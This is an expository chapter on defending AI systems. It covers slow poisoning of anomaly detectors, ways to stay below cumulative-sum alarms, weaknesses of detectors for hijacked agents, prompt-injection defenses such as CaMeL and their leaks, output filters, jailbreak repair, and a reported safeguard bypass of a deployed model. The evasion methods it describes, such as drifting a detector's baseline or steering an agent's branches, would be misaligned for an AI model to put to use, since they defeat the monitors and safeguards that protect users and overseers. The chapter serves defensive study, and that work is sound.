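### Slow poisoning of a network detector

Detectors that use a more complex model of normal behavior can have the same weakness. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a detector that watches for floods of traffic on Abilene, a US research network with 12 main nodes. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so principal component analysis (PCA) can describe most of the variation with four patterns. The detector subtracts those patterns and raises an alarm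 if too much traffic remains. It retrains every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing whatever it flagged.

An attacker who plans to flood one route can first send extra, uneven traffic along it. When the detector is next retrained, it learns to treat large swings on that route as normal. With clean training data, the detector missed about 4% of floods. After one week of extra traffic that raised the average on the affected links by 10%, it missed 24%.

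The slow version spread the increase over several weeks. When traffic grew by 5% a week, the detector missed half of all floods after three weeks. Nelson reports that a one-week attack needs an increase of about 18% for the same result. Three weeks of 5% growth compound to about 16%, so the slow attack needs nearly as large an increase. Its main benefit to the attacker is that no single week stands out. The detector rejected only about 5% of the added traffic in the slower campaigns, and the rest went into its training data.

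The slow attacks ran on simulated traffic with no long-term trend, but Abilene's real traffic changed so much that the PCA detector often performed poorly from one week to the next even without an attack. This difference makes the exact figures less reliable, but it gives no reason to trust the detector more.

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presents a defense that replaces the usual measures of average and spread with ones based on medians, which a minority of extreme values can't move far. In the tests Nelson describes, it performed nearly as well as the original on clean data. After ten weeks of 2% growth, attackers evaded it less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 50% for the original. Against growth of 5% or 15% a week, its miss rate rose for a few weeks and then fell, because the poisoned traffic became unusual enough to reject.

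The slowest attacks still made progress, though they seemed to level off eventually. The researchers had also designed their attacks for the original detector, and Nelson lists what the worst attack on the new one would be as an open question. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue University dissertation, estimates how many poisoned samples an attacker would need against three other common types of detector. A company should want such an estimate before relying on one of these detectors.

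### Adding up small changes

A detector that judges each day alone misses an increase that is small but steady. A cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of the excess:

new total = max(0, old total + today's value − μ − k)

Here μ is the normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The test raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold h. On a normal day the allowance usually brings the total down toward zero, but a lasting increase makes the total grow.

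Suppose an account averages 100 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and its average then rises to 110. The table compares three alarms, assuming daily totals follow a bell curve and don't depend on one another.

| Alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in catching the rise to 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Any day above 130 | 740 days | 44 days |
| Cumulative sum, k = 5, h = 50 | About 930 days | 10 days |
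| Cumulative sum, k = 5, h = 80 | About 19,000 days | 16 days |

Raising h makes false alarms far rarer and adds only a few days of delay. Real usage is less regular, since a customer who starts a new project may send twice as many requests for months. The test can detect a change, but not whether the reason for it is innocent.

The test also limits the total excess, whether or not traffic follows a bell curve. If no alarm has sounded, the excess over any T days is at most kT + h. With k = 5 and h = 50, an account can send at most 1,875 extra requests in a year. An attacker who knows the settings and controls the whole account can get close to that limit by sending 105 requests every day. An attacker who hides among other people's requests is more likely to trigger an alarm, because random variation in those requests can push the total over the threshold. Adding five requests a day to such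 traffic would trigger an alarm after 38 days on average, and adding two or three would trigger one after about 140 days.

This guarantee fails if the company keeps recalculating μ from recent traffic. With monthly updates, an attacker who sends 105 requests a day for a month raises μ to 105 and can then move to 110. After a year, the account could be sending 160 requests a day without triggering an alarm.

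### Why most alarms are false

As with a single warning sign on an account, most alarms are false when attackers are rare. If 100 of a service's million accounts belong to attackers, an alarm that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of innocent customers will flag 90 attackers and 9,999 innocent customers. In general:

share of alarms that are correct = (a × t) / [a × t + (1 − a) × f]

where a is the share of accounts that belong to attackers, t is the share of attackers the alarm catches, and f is the share of innocent accounts it flags. For half the alarms to be correct in this example, f would have to fall from 1% to 0.009%.

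Repeated checks make this worse. If the company runs the test every week and the errors are independent, 41% of innocent customers will trigger an alarm at least once a year. Even the cumulative-sum test, which gives each account a false alarm only once in 930 days, would produce more than 1,000 false alarms a day across a million accounts. Raising h to 80 would cut that to about 52 a day, which a small team might be able to review.

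In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) show that tests can easily hide how many false alerts a detector raises when attacks are rare. They audited 11 evaluations of detectors that look for signs of hijacking in an agent's record of actions. Attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the test samples, far more than most companies would see. They also tested several detectors. One had an AUC of 0.879, but when 2% of sessions were attacks, it raised about 12 false alerts for every correct one. When 0.1% were attacks, only 0.4% of its alerts were correct.

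The share of the same detector's alerts that were correct also depended on whether the harmless sessions in the test resembled attacks or were ordinary. It ranged from 4% to 12% when 2% of sessions were attacks. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes another detector, which wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

### Slow attackers and AI agents

Recent research on agents uses "drift" for several different problems. *DriftNet* (2026) looks for an agent drifting away from its user's task within a single session. It caught 93% of attacks with delayed effects, while a simpler detector that relied on surface features caught 17%. This is useful against an attacker who waits a few steps, but the test didn't cover one who spends months shifting the detector's baseline for normal behavior.

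*DriftGuard* (2026) addresses attacks on agents that store memories and use them in later sessions. An attacker can plant a false memory that does harm only much later. DriftGuard tries to measure how much each memory contributed to a change in the agent's behavior. The obvious way to do this is to remove one memory at a time and rerun the task, but that takes a lot of computation when the agent uses many memories.

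Abbasi and colleagues found that only one of the 11 evaluations of these detectors included an attacker who adapts. Their own experiments also assumed an attacker who doesn't adapt, but they did check how longer injected text, which an attacker can easily produce, would affect detection. One detector went from catching 77% of attacks to 3%, and another from 68% to zero. They didn't check whether the longer injections would still hijack the agent.

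The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one collection of agent sessions also did no better than chance on another. A company would therefore have to retrain such a detector on its own traffic, and probably keep retraining it as its agents get new tools. Retraining would expose the detector to the gradual shifting described above. A monitor that uses a general-purpose language model to judge each action avoids this, because it doesn't learn from the company's traffic. The one they tested did much better on the second collection, with an AUC of 0.93. But when 2% of sessions were attacks, only about 10% of its alerts were correct when it used an open model, and 32% when it used Claude Sonnet 5.5.

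### Choosing what the detector may learn

The most direct protection is a frozen reference, a set of checked data that the detector never updates. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends comparing current inputs with a trusted "golden" reference of this kind. The company can let its detector update on recent traffic, but stop the updates if the average moves more than, say, 0.1r from the reference. This limits the total shift, no matter how slowly the attacker works.

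Eventually honest traffic will also cross that limit, and someone will have to approve a new reference. Each approval may let the attacker shift the detector by another 0.1r. In Kloft and Laskov's data, a shift of 0.1r would have let in four of the 20 exploits, and a shift of 0.2r would have let in all of them. Reviewers should therefore compare a proposed reference with both the original and the latest one, and find out which customers caused the change.

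Capping each account's influence makes it harder for an attacker to supply a large share of the data. The company can do this by averaging each account's requests and then averaging the accounts, so that an account with a million requests counts no more than one with ten. If attackers have A accounts and honest customers have H, the largest possible shift under the limited-share formula is r × A/H. With 10,000 honest accounts, an attacker would need about 580 accounts for the closest of the 20 exploits and 1,790 for the farthest. A lone attacker would struggle to get that many, but some distillation campaigns allegedly used tens of thousands. Excluding new accounts for their first few months would make the attack harder still, but the detector would be slower to learn how new customers behave.

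A company can also compare a baseline that updates quickly with one that updates slowly. Suppose the fast baseline moves halfway toward the latest traffic each week, while the slow one moves 1/26 of the way. If traffic drifts by a steady amount each week, the gap between the baselines eventually reaches 24 times that amount. An alarm set at a gap of 0.1r would catch a drift of 0.01r a week after about 15 weeks, when traffic would have moved 0.15r.

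An attacker who stays just below 0.0042r a week would never trigger this alarm and could move the baseline by about 0.2r in a year. Comparing the two baselines therefore limits how fast the attacker can move the baseline, but not how far. The comparison works well as an everyday check because no one has to approve a reference, while the frozen reference limits how far the baseline can move between reviews.

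## Controls that hold for every attempt, or state how fast they weaken

A filter that stops 99.9% of attacks gives the attacker a new chance with every attempt. But if a banking agent can send money only to accounts on a fixed list, an attacker gains nothing by repeating a forbidden request, because the same rule applies every time. This control can still fail if the list is wrong or the code that enforces it has a bug.

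Test results alone are often not enough to distinguish these two kinds of defense. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compared two ways to stop an agent from obeying malicious text in its memory. One was a paragraph in the agent's instructions telling it to ignore commands in outside content. The other was a gate in ordinary code that refused high-risk actions unless the platform had recorded the user's confirmation. Neither let an attack through in seven rounds of adaptive attempts. Behind the gate, the model proposed the forbidden action in 83% of cases, and the gate blocked it every time. With the paragraph, the model still proposed the action in 37% of cases, but left out details needed to carry it out. A more persuasive attack could get past the paragraph, while the gate would fail only if someone could forge a confirmation. The paragraph also stopped the agent from completing any of 20 legitimate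 tasks, while the gate stopped none. This was a small test of a simple agent.

### Limiting what an agent may do

Permission limits restrict which tools an agent can use and with what inputs. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested adaptive attacks on five defenses that had kept the attack success rate near zero under static attacks. Only Progent, which limits the agent's tool calls, withstood the adaptive attacks. The success rate against PIGuard, a filter that Nasr and colleagues had also broken, rose from 0% to 28%.

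Permission limits work best when the user says exactly what the agent should do. Across the ten defenses that Ma and colleagues tested, attacks succeeded far more often when the user let an email or web page determine the agent's actions. If the user says "do whatever Bob's email asks", a rule based on that request can block little.

A permission to send email also doesn't restrict what the email may contain. Information-flow limits address this by recording where each piece of data came from and who may see it, then restricting which actions the data can influence.

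### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, the best-known system of this kind. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder.

1. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: fetch the email, extract the address, send the reminder.
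2. An interpreter runs the program. It passes the email to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return a value, in this case an address.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and permitted readers. Anything computed from that value inherits the tags.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the tags. The address came from an email that anyone could have sent, so the system asks the user for approval unless it is a known contact.

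A malicious email can't add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never sees the email, but it can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) acknowledges that the two-model design he proposed in 2023 left this gap. CaMeL's tags and policies are meant to close it.

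### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL's main guarantee is that untrusted data can't introduce an action the program didn't already contain. This follows from the design and holds however many malicious emails arrive. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) points out that CaMeL has no theorem showing that its interpreter tracks data correctly, and describes two leaks.

In one leak, a program sets a variable only if a secret condition is false. When the condition is true, the interpreter skips that line and never tags the variable as secret, although its value now reveals the secret. In the other, ordinary code around the interpreter reruns failed programs, and whether a policy blocked a run can reveal one bit of a secret. One bit is usually harmless, but nothing tracks the reruns, so an attacker can collect a different bit each time. Extracting a four-digit PIN would take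 14 runs.

Even a perfect interpreter would leave other risks. CaMeL protects users from other people's text, but it trusts the user's request, so it doesn't stop a user who asks for harmful help. It also relies on correct policies. *SoK* (2026) adds that several permitted flows can combine into a harmful one, and that side channels, such as how long a program takes to run, can still leak information.

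An attacker can also influence which of the program's existing branches the agent follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The programs included a step for closing cookie notices, so the researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it. Two extra layers of checking did not reliably stop such attacks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) limits which operations an agent can perform on each site, which narrows the problem but leaves open how to check free-form content inside a permitted operation.

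### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely. Most come from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in areas such as banking and travel. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites an early completion rate of 67% and attributes many of the failures to treating all untrusted data as equally risky. Debenedetti and colleagues later reported 77%, compared with 84% for an agent with no defense.

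Other researchers have found much larger drops in task completion. In tests for *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. Garby and colleagues reran the banking tasks with two models. CaMeL completed 67% and 71% of them with its policies off, but only 37.5% with either model when the policies were on. These tests used different models and adaptations, so they don't give a single figure for how much task completion drops in exchange for the guarantee. A company should measure the drop on its own tasks, with the policies it plans to use.

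A fixed program especially limits an agent that can't know in advance what it will find. In debugging, for example, each error message determines the next step. Foerster and colleagues tested their version of CaMeL on 109 computer tasks that an undefended agent had completed. It completed 31 of them with one plan, and 62 if success with any of five plans counted. *Kairos* (2026) left CaMeL out of its tests on open-ended tasks because CaMeL fixes its program before the task begins.

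*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) notes that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy, so the benchmark probably understates this cost. The paper also criticizes fixed policies. One CaMeL policy lets the agent send money only to recipients the user has named, so it would block a request to pay a bill whose recipient appears only in the invoice. But if the user asks to repay Joe for some flowers and the agent looks up the price online, a malicious page could inflate the amount without breaking the rule.

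Asking the user to approve exceptions recovers some of the lost tasks. Willison worries that people who see too many of these requests will start approving everything. A persistent attacker could then keep trying until a user approves a harmful request.

### Systems that extend the guarantee

CaMeL protects a single agent, and the protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which every agent ran CaMeL. One agent read a database containing a malicious instruction and passed the text along. The next agent received it as part of its user's request, trusted it, and emailed private data to an outsider. The paper's fix sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On the paper's benchmark, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent,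 and zero with the fix. But no attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without a defense, so the argument from the fix's design is better evidence for it than the benchmark result.

In a separate test on multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The fix lowered it by about three more points on average. The loss may therefore be smaller with better models, although these tests ran without security policies.

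*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defends browser agents by having website operators label which parts of a page are trustworthy and who may read them. The system hides untrusted text from the agent and requires approval for actions that break its rules. The researchers tested it by letting the attacker choose the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text. This is a good test of a rule that should hold on every attempt, because the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the attack is. All the attacks failed, and the agents completed 67 to 86% of legitimate tasks, depending on the model. The guarantee requires operators to label their pages correctly, and ordinary web pages don't have these labels today.

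Garby and colleagues offer the strongest proof so far. They built an interpreter with machine-checked theorems about how it tracks data. An agent running on it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to make a payment described in a file that the attacker had replaced. The agent used an explicit override, called endorsement, to let the file's contents determine the payment. Rules about where data comes from cannot prevent this, because they cannot distinguish a real bill from a forged one in the same file.

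Partial copies of these designs may not provide the same protection. *INFUSE* (2026) tested simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent that checked only an agent's commands, and found no clear reduction in attacks. This finding does not extend to the full systems.

### An output filter that held for 500 rounds

A much simpler rule is to check a model's answers for information that must stay secret. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, such as an access token, in a model's instructions. An automated attacker made ten attempts per round and learned from the replies. Leaking all three secrets scored 0.9 out of 1, the threshold for a critical leak.

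| Defense | First critical leak |
|---|---|
| Fixed patterns and a model that screen the user's input | Round 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | Round 49 |
| Tags marking the user's text as data | Round 84 |
| Instructions ranked above the user's text | Round 247 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | Round 277 |
| All of the above together | None in 500 rounds, but 23 minor leaks |
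| Output filter, alone or with all the others | No leaks recorded in 500 rounds |

Every individual defense that relied on a model leaked critically in under 300 rounds, though most had looked strong in a 25-round test. The attacker typically made little progress for a long time and then broke through in a single round. The combination without an output filter did much better, with a worst score of 0.1.

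The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the instructions. No attack got past it in 500 rounds, or 5,000 attempts. Even if those attempts were independent draws from one fixed attack, the 3/n limit would still allow a success rate of up to 0.06% per attempt. No attack succeeded in six further runs either. Deep and colleagues report a total of 15,000 attempts for those six runs, but six runs of 5,000 make 30,000.

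More attempts of this kind would add little evidence, because the scoring program and the filter both looked for exact matches. If the model had paraphrased its instructions or encoded a secret, the reply could have passed the filter and still scored zero. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells AI security testing, acknowledge this gap. They also didn't test attacks that build up over a conversation.

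The code guarantees that no listed string gets out unaltered, however often the attacker tries, provided that it runs on every reply and has no bugs. This is useful for protecting a password, but the guarantee doesn't extend to dangerous advice, because nobody can list every sentence that would help someone build a weapon. The filter can also block legitimate answers when the protected text contains ordinary phrases. The experiment measured leaks but not how many useful answers the filter blocked.

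### Removing the capability

Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping secrets out of the model's instructions. If a separate program holds the password and logs in when needed, no prompt can make the model reveal it. Similarly, an agent without a payment tool can't make payments unless another of its tools allows it to. Repeated attempts can't restore what was removed, and a company can verify the removal by checking what the model receives and which programs it can run. However, honest users lose the feature too.

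Removing knowledge is harder to verify. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material on biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models performed poorly on that subject, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training, a tougher test than an ordinary customer could run by sending prompts. But they could still use the information if it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. An attacker who can find the right documents may therefore get around the removal without defeating any safeguard.

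Removing knowledge after training has been less reliable. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) studied a model after "unlearning", in which developers alter a trained model to suppress a subject. Further training on just ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities. Some jailbreaks also worked, so even an attacker who could only send prompts could recover some of the suppressed knowledge from this model.

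Filtering training data probably works best where the danger depends on specialized facts. But in cybersecurity, a model trained without any description of an attack may still be able to derive the attack from general programming knowledge. A filter broad enough to prevent that could make the model much worse at writing and repairing software.

A company can also offer the public a restricted version of a model and reserve the full one for approved customers. This counts as removal only if the public version lacks the capability. If both versions use the same underlying model and the public one has stricter filters, attackers can keep trying to get past the filters.

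### A guarantee that states its own decay

Some controls weaken with every use but come with a proven limit on how much. The main example is differential privacy, which protects individuals when an organization publishes statistics about them. Suppose a hospital answers questions about its patients and adds random noise to each answer. Let D and D′ be two versions of its records that differ by one patient, and let S be any set of possible answers. The method M has a privacy loss of at most ε (epsilon) if:

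P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

With ε = 0.1, including one patient's record can raise the chance of any result by at most about 11%. Someone who thought a patient had a 1% chance of being in the records could raise that estimate to at most 1.1% after one answer.

The losses add up. A hundred answers at 0.1 each cost at most 10 by simple addition, which is a weak guarantee, since it would allow the same person's estimate to rise from 1% to 99.6%. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved in 2010 that the total usually grows more slowly, if the hospital accepts a small allowance δ (delta), roughly the chance that the stated limit fails. For k answers:

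total ε = ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = one in a million, this gives 5.26 + 1.05, or about 6.3. Both results are valid upper limits, so the hospital can use the smaller one.

| Answers at ε = 0.1 | Simple addition | Advanced composition, δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27 |

Both limits hold even if the attacker uses each answer to choose the next question. Opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker if the hospital counts every answer against a single budget for the data. If it gave 50 accounts a budget of 1 each, their users could pool the answers, and the total by simple addition would be 50.

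This protection makes the hospital's answers less accurate. A standard way to publish a count with ε = 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14. If the hospital simply adds up the ε values, keeping the total ε for 100 counts at 1 requires ε = 0.01 for each, which raises the noise to about 141. Advanced composition reduces it to about 77. Either amount matters little for a count of 10,000 patients but would make a count of 50 useless. Honest researchers' queries also use up the budget, and when it runs out, the hospital has to stop answering or accept a weaker guarantee.

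### Why jailbreak filters have no such budget

The hospital can do this accounting because it chooses the noise and therefore knows the most that any one record can affect an answer. A filter's developer knows only how often the test prompts got through. A prompt that nobody has tried yet may get through more often than any of these, perhaps half the time.

If a developer could prove that every possible attempt had at most a one-in-a-million chance of success, whatever the attacker had learned before, then adding up those chances would show that an attacker with 10,000 attempts had at most a 1% chance of succeeding. Nobody has such a proof for a filter on open-ended requests, and adaptive attacks have repeatedly found prompts with far higher success rates than the tests suggested.

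Also, a single answer from a jailbroken model may contain everything the attacker wanted, whereas one more answer from the hospital adds at most 0.1 to the privacy loss. A company can cap the number of attempts or blocked requests, as a certificate for training data caps the number of poisoned examples. But without a proven limit on what each attempt can achieve, the company can't work out from the cap how much risk remains.

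## Repairing defenses between attacks

A company that can't prove a limit on what each attempt can achieve can still limit how long a successful attack keeps working. Its defense then depends on how long the attacker takes to find a breach, meaning a working way past the defense, compared with how long the company takes to notice and close it.

### Counting the days a breach stays open

A simple measure of exposure is:

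exposure = breaches found per month × average days each one stays open

Suppose attackers find two breaches a month and each works for ten days. On average, about 0.67 breaches are open at once (20 breach-days over a 30-day month). If attackers find breaches at random times, the chance that at least one is open at a given moment is 1 − e^(−0.67), or about 49%.

| Breaches found per month | Days open | Breach-days per month | Chance that at least one is open |
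|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 49% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 28% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 49% |

In this example, a company that closes breaches five times as fast gains more than one that makes them twice as hard to find. But if attackers automate their search and find ten breaches a month, the gain disappears.

A breach stays open for the time it takes to notice it plus the time it takes to fix it. If detection takes eight days and repair takes two, halving the repair time saves one day, while halving the detection time saves four. A careful attacker can delay detection by using a breach rarely, or keep a second breach in reserve for when the first stops working. The company can't count breaches it never notices, so it will usually underestimate its exposure if it relies on its own records.

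Repairs to ordinary software are slow by comparison. *SoK*, a survey of AI in software vulnerability research, examined 1,417 advisories from a program that gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Among flaws that attackers were known to have exploited within 90 days of publication, the median time to official confirmation of an attack was two to five days. A company that hosts its own filter can make repairs much faster because it doesn't have to wait for customers to install anything. It can still fall behind if reports arrive faster than its staff can handle them. By November 2026, vendors had fixed 506 of the 2,118 flaws that one program in the survey had reported.

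### From report to repair

A repair usually involves six steps.

1. Collect reports from customers, outside researchers, internal testers and monitoring systems, and reproduce each breach.
2. Rate its severity, to decide what to fix first and whether to act before a full fix is ready.
3. Put a temporary block in place, such as a text pattern, a stricter filter setting or the suspension of one feature.
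4. Retrain the filter on the breach, on variations of it and on harmless requests that look similar.
5. Run regression tests, which check that old attacks still fail and that ordinary requests still get through.
6. Look for variants that get past the repaired filter.

Skipping the last step can leave the attacker with very little work. If a company takes two days to block one wording and the attacker needs an hour to find another, the repair delays the attacker by only an hour.

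### Learning from a single example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers rely less on a filter that resists every attack and get better at learning from the first few attacks that succeed. They took one example of each of six jailbreak strategies, had a language model write up to 1,000 variations of each example, and trained a filter on the variations.

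Averaged over three models, this cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks that used the same strategies and by 93.6% on variants the filter had not seen. Without the variations, the average success rate after the repair was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with them. Automatically written text patterns also worked well against the original strategies but much less well against variants, so they are better suited to a temporary block than to a lasting repair.

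The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests. That result may be optimistic, since Peng and colleagues drew the harmless requests for training and testing from the same collection. They also fixed the variants in advance, so no attacker was trying to get past the repaired filter. They assumed the company could recognize a successful jailbreak after it happened, which is often the slow part of the repair.

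Later systems were designed to detect new attacks automatically. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) flags prompts that look unlike its training data and learns from them. It learned to stop some simple template attacks after two updates, but attacks that used encoded text or Zulu took longer and often remained harder to block.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair system that the security company Sangfor runs on a commercial filter. Once staff confirm a new threat, AI agents write about 4,000 training examples, check them and retrain the filter. A repair takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Over two months, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats without help. The exception was an attack in a language for which the agents wrote poor training data.

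Repair can reduce both missed attacks and false blocks. For requests that help people gamble, the filter's detection rate rose from 43% to 99%, and its false-block rate on harmless requests about gambling fell from 18% to 1.5%.

The 16 hours start only when staff confirm the threat. For harms that nobody has named yet, the system alerts staff after it finds at least 30 similar conversations, so an attacker who starts only 20 may never trigger a repair. *AdaptiveGuard* failed differently when Ming and colleagues tested it, never adapting to two new kinds of misinformation because the text looked ordinary.

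Sangfor's regression test can also miss a gradual decline over many repairs. It scores the filter out of 100 on each threat, counting both misses and false blocks. A new version passes if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and no more than five points below the previous version on any earlier one. A filter could therefore lose four points on an earlier threat in each of six rounds and pass every time. In practice, the score on the first repaired threat fell only from 96.7 to 96.2 over the next five rounds. A company can catch such a decline by also comparing each new version with the best earlier score on each threat.

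### What happened when attackers came back

Evidence from attackers who return after being blocked is rare. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found some in Tensor Trust, an online game released in 2023. Each player wrote instructions telling a language model to guard a virtual bank account, and other players tried to break in with prompt injections. Players could read the full text of every attack on their account and then rewrite their instructions.

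The researchers grouped near-identical attacks into families and tracked each family after it first broke a player's defense. Later attacks from the same family succeeded 52% of the time before the player changed the defense and 22% afterward. Against other players, the same families succeeded 25% of the time before the change and 26% after it, so the attacks had not stopped working everywhere.

The drop from 52% to 22% does not isolate the effect of repair, because players chose whether and when to change their defenses and attackers chose whether to come back. The two figures also come largely from different breaches. The 52% figure covers 913 attacks after 309 breaches, and the 22% figure covers 9,907 attacks after 1,243 breaches. Some decline might have occurred without repair, because every case begins with an attack that had just worked, perhaps by luck.

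Two further comparisons make it unlikely that luck explains most of the drop. When players made no change, later attacks from the same family still succeeded 55% of the time, although those players may have differed in other ways. Chen and colleagues also examined 203 breaches in which the same family attacked both the player who made a change and other players, before and after the change. The success rate fell by 24.5 percentage points more against the player who made the change (95% interval about 13 to 36 points). These cases involved unusually popular attacks and experienced players, and five attack families accounted for 45% of the weight in the estimate. Repair probably helped, but the benefit could be much larger or smaller elsewhere, especially since the game used language models from 2023.

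Many of the repairs were also narrow. The extra drop in attack success was 47 points for the exact text that had caused the breach, but only 16.5 points for the attack family under its loosest definition. Even the exact text still worked 36% of the time after a change to the defense, which is far too often if the attacker can resend it.

Repairing one defense did not protect the others, and the record players used to repair their defenses also helped them attack other players. Of the attacks that had beaten them, players used 10% against someone else within a week, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating but had never reached them. About 23% of successful hijacks used text that the attacker had first received as a victim. Chen and colleagues suggest testing reports that describe the technique without the full text, or that release the text only after a repair. A company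 that publishes a jailbreak as soon as it fixes its own filter may therefore help attackers get past other companies' filters.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic offered only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then reported a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Kahn (2026), the method amounted to asking the model to fix some code. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

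On June 12, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those who worked at Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. For 19 days, the suspension stopped all use of Fable 5 through Anthropic's service, both misuse and legitimate use.

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

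The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't measure how hard it would be to find another. Someone might also get past the new classifier by retrying, but Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

Fixing a filter that wrongly blocks harmless requests can take longer than fixing the original breach. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for Fable's biology filter to allow more harmless uses, then retrained the filter and checked that it still caught dangerous requests.

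### Was the response proportionate?

Critics argued that the government had treated a minor bypass as an emergency. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). She agreed that the bypass was easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Stan (2026) reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the ban. They said the ban disarmed defenders while a Chinese competitor filled the gap.

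Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage companies from being open with the government about their models (Fortune, 2026). That would be a serious problem when repairs depend on reports. If reporting a flaw can take a product off the market, companies have a reason to stop looking for flaws, or at least to stop sharing them.

The case for intervention starts from Anthropic's own judgment that the model was too dangerous to release widely without safeguards. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that if people can easily get around those safeguards, Fable could pose the kind of national security risk that would prompt governments to act on other technologies. A government that has just learned of a bypass also may not know how extensive it is, and attackers could keep using it while the government finds out.

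The disagreement therefore depends mainly on whether the bypass unlocked the dangerous abilities or only ordinary ones. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. That is good evidence that this bypass added little risk, even though it comes from the company with the most to lose. It doesn't show whether officials could have known this on June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the order gave no details of the concern, which also made it harder for the company to offer a repair as an alternative to suspension.

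### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Developers and governments had no agreed way to rank such reports. Shortly after Fable's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that some of the published answers didn't come from Fable and the rest contained only general public information.

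Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating is based on the total score across four questions.

| Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| How much ability does the attacker gain? | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The answers match or speed up the work of experts |
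| How broadly does the technique work? | On a single vulnerability | On many targets and kinds of attack |
| How easily can someone turn it into an attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| How easily can someone obtain it? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public or very easy to find |

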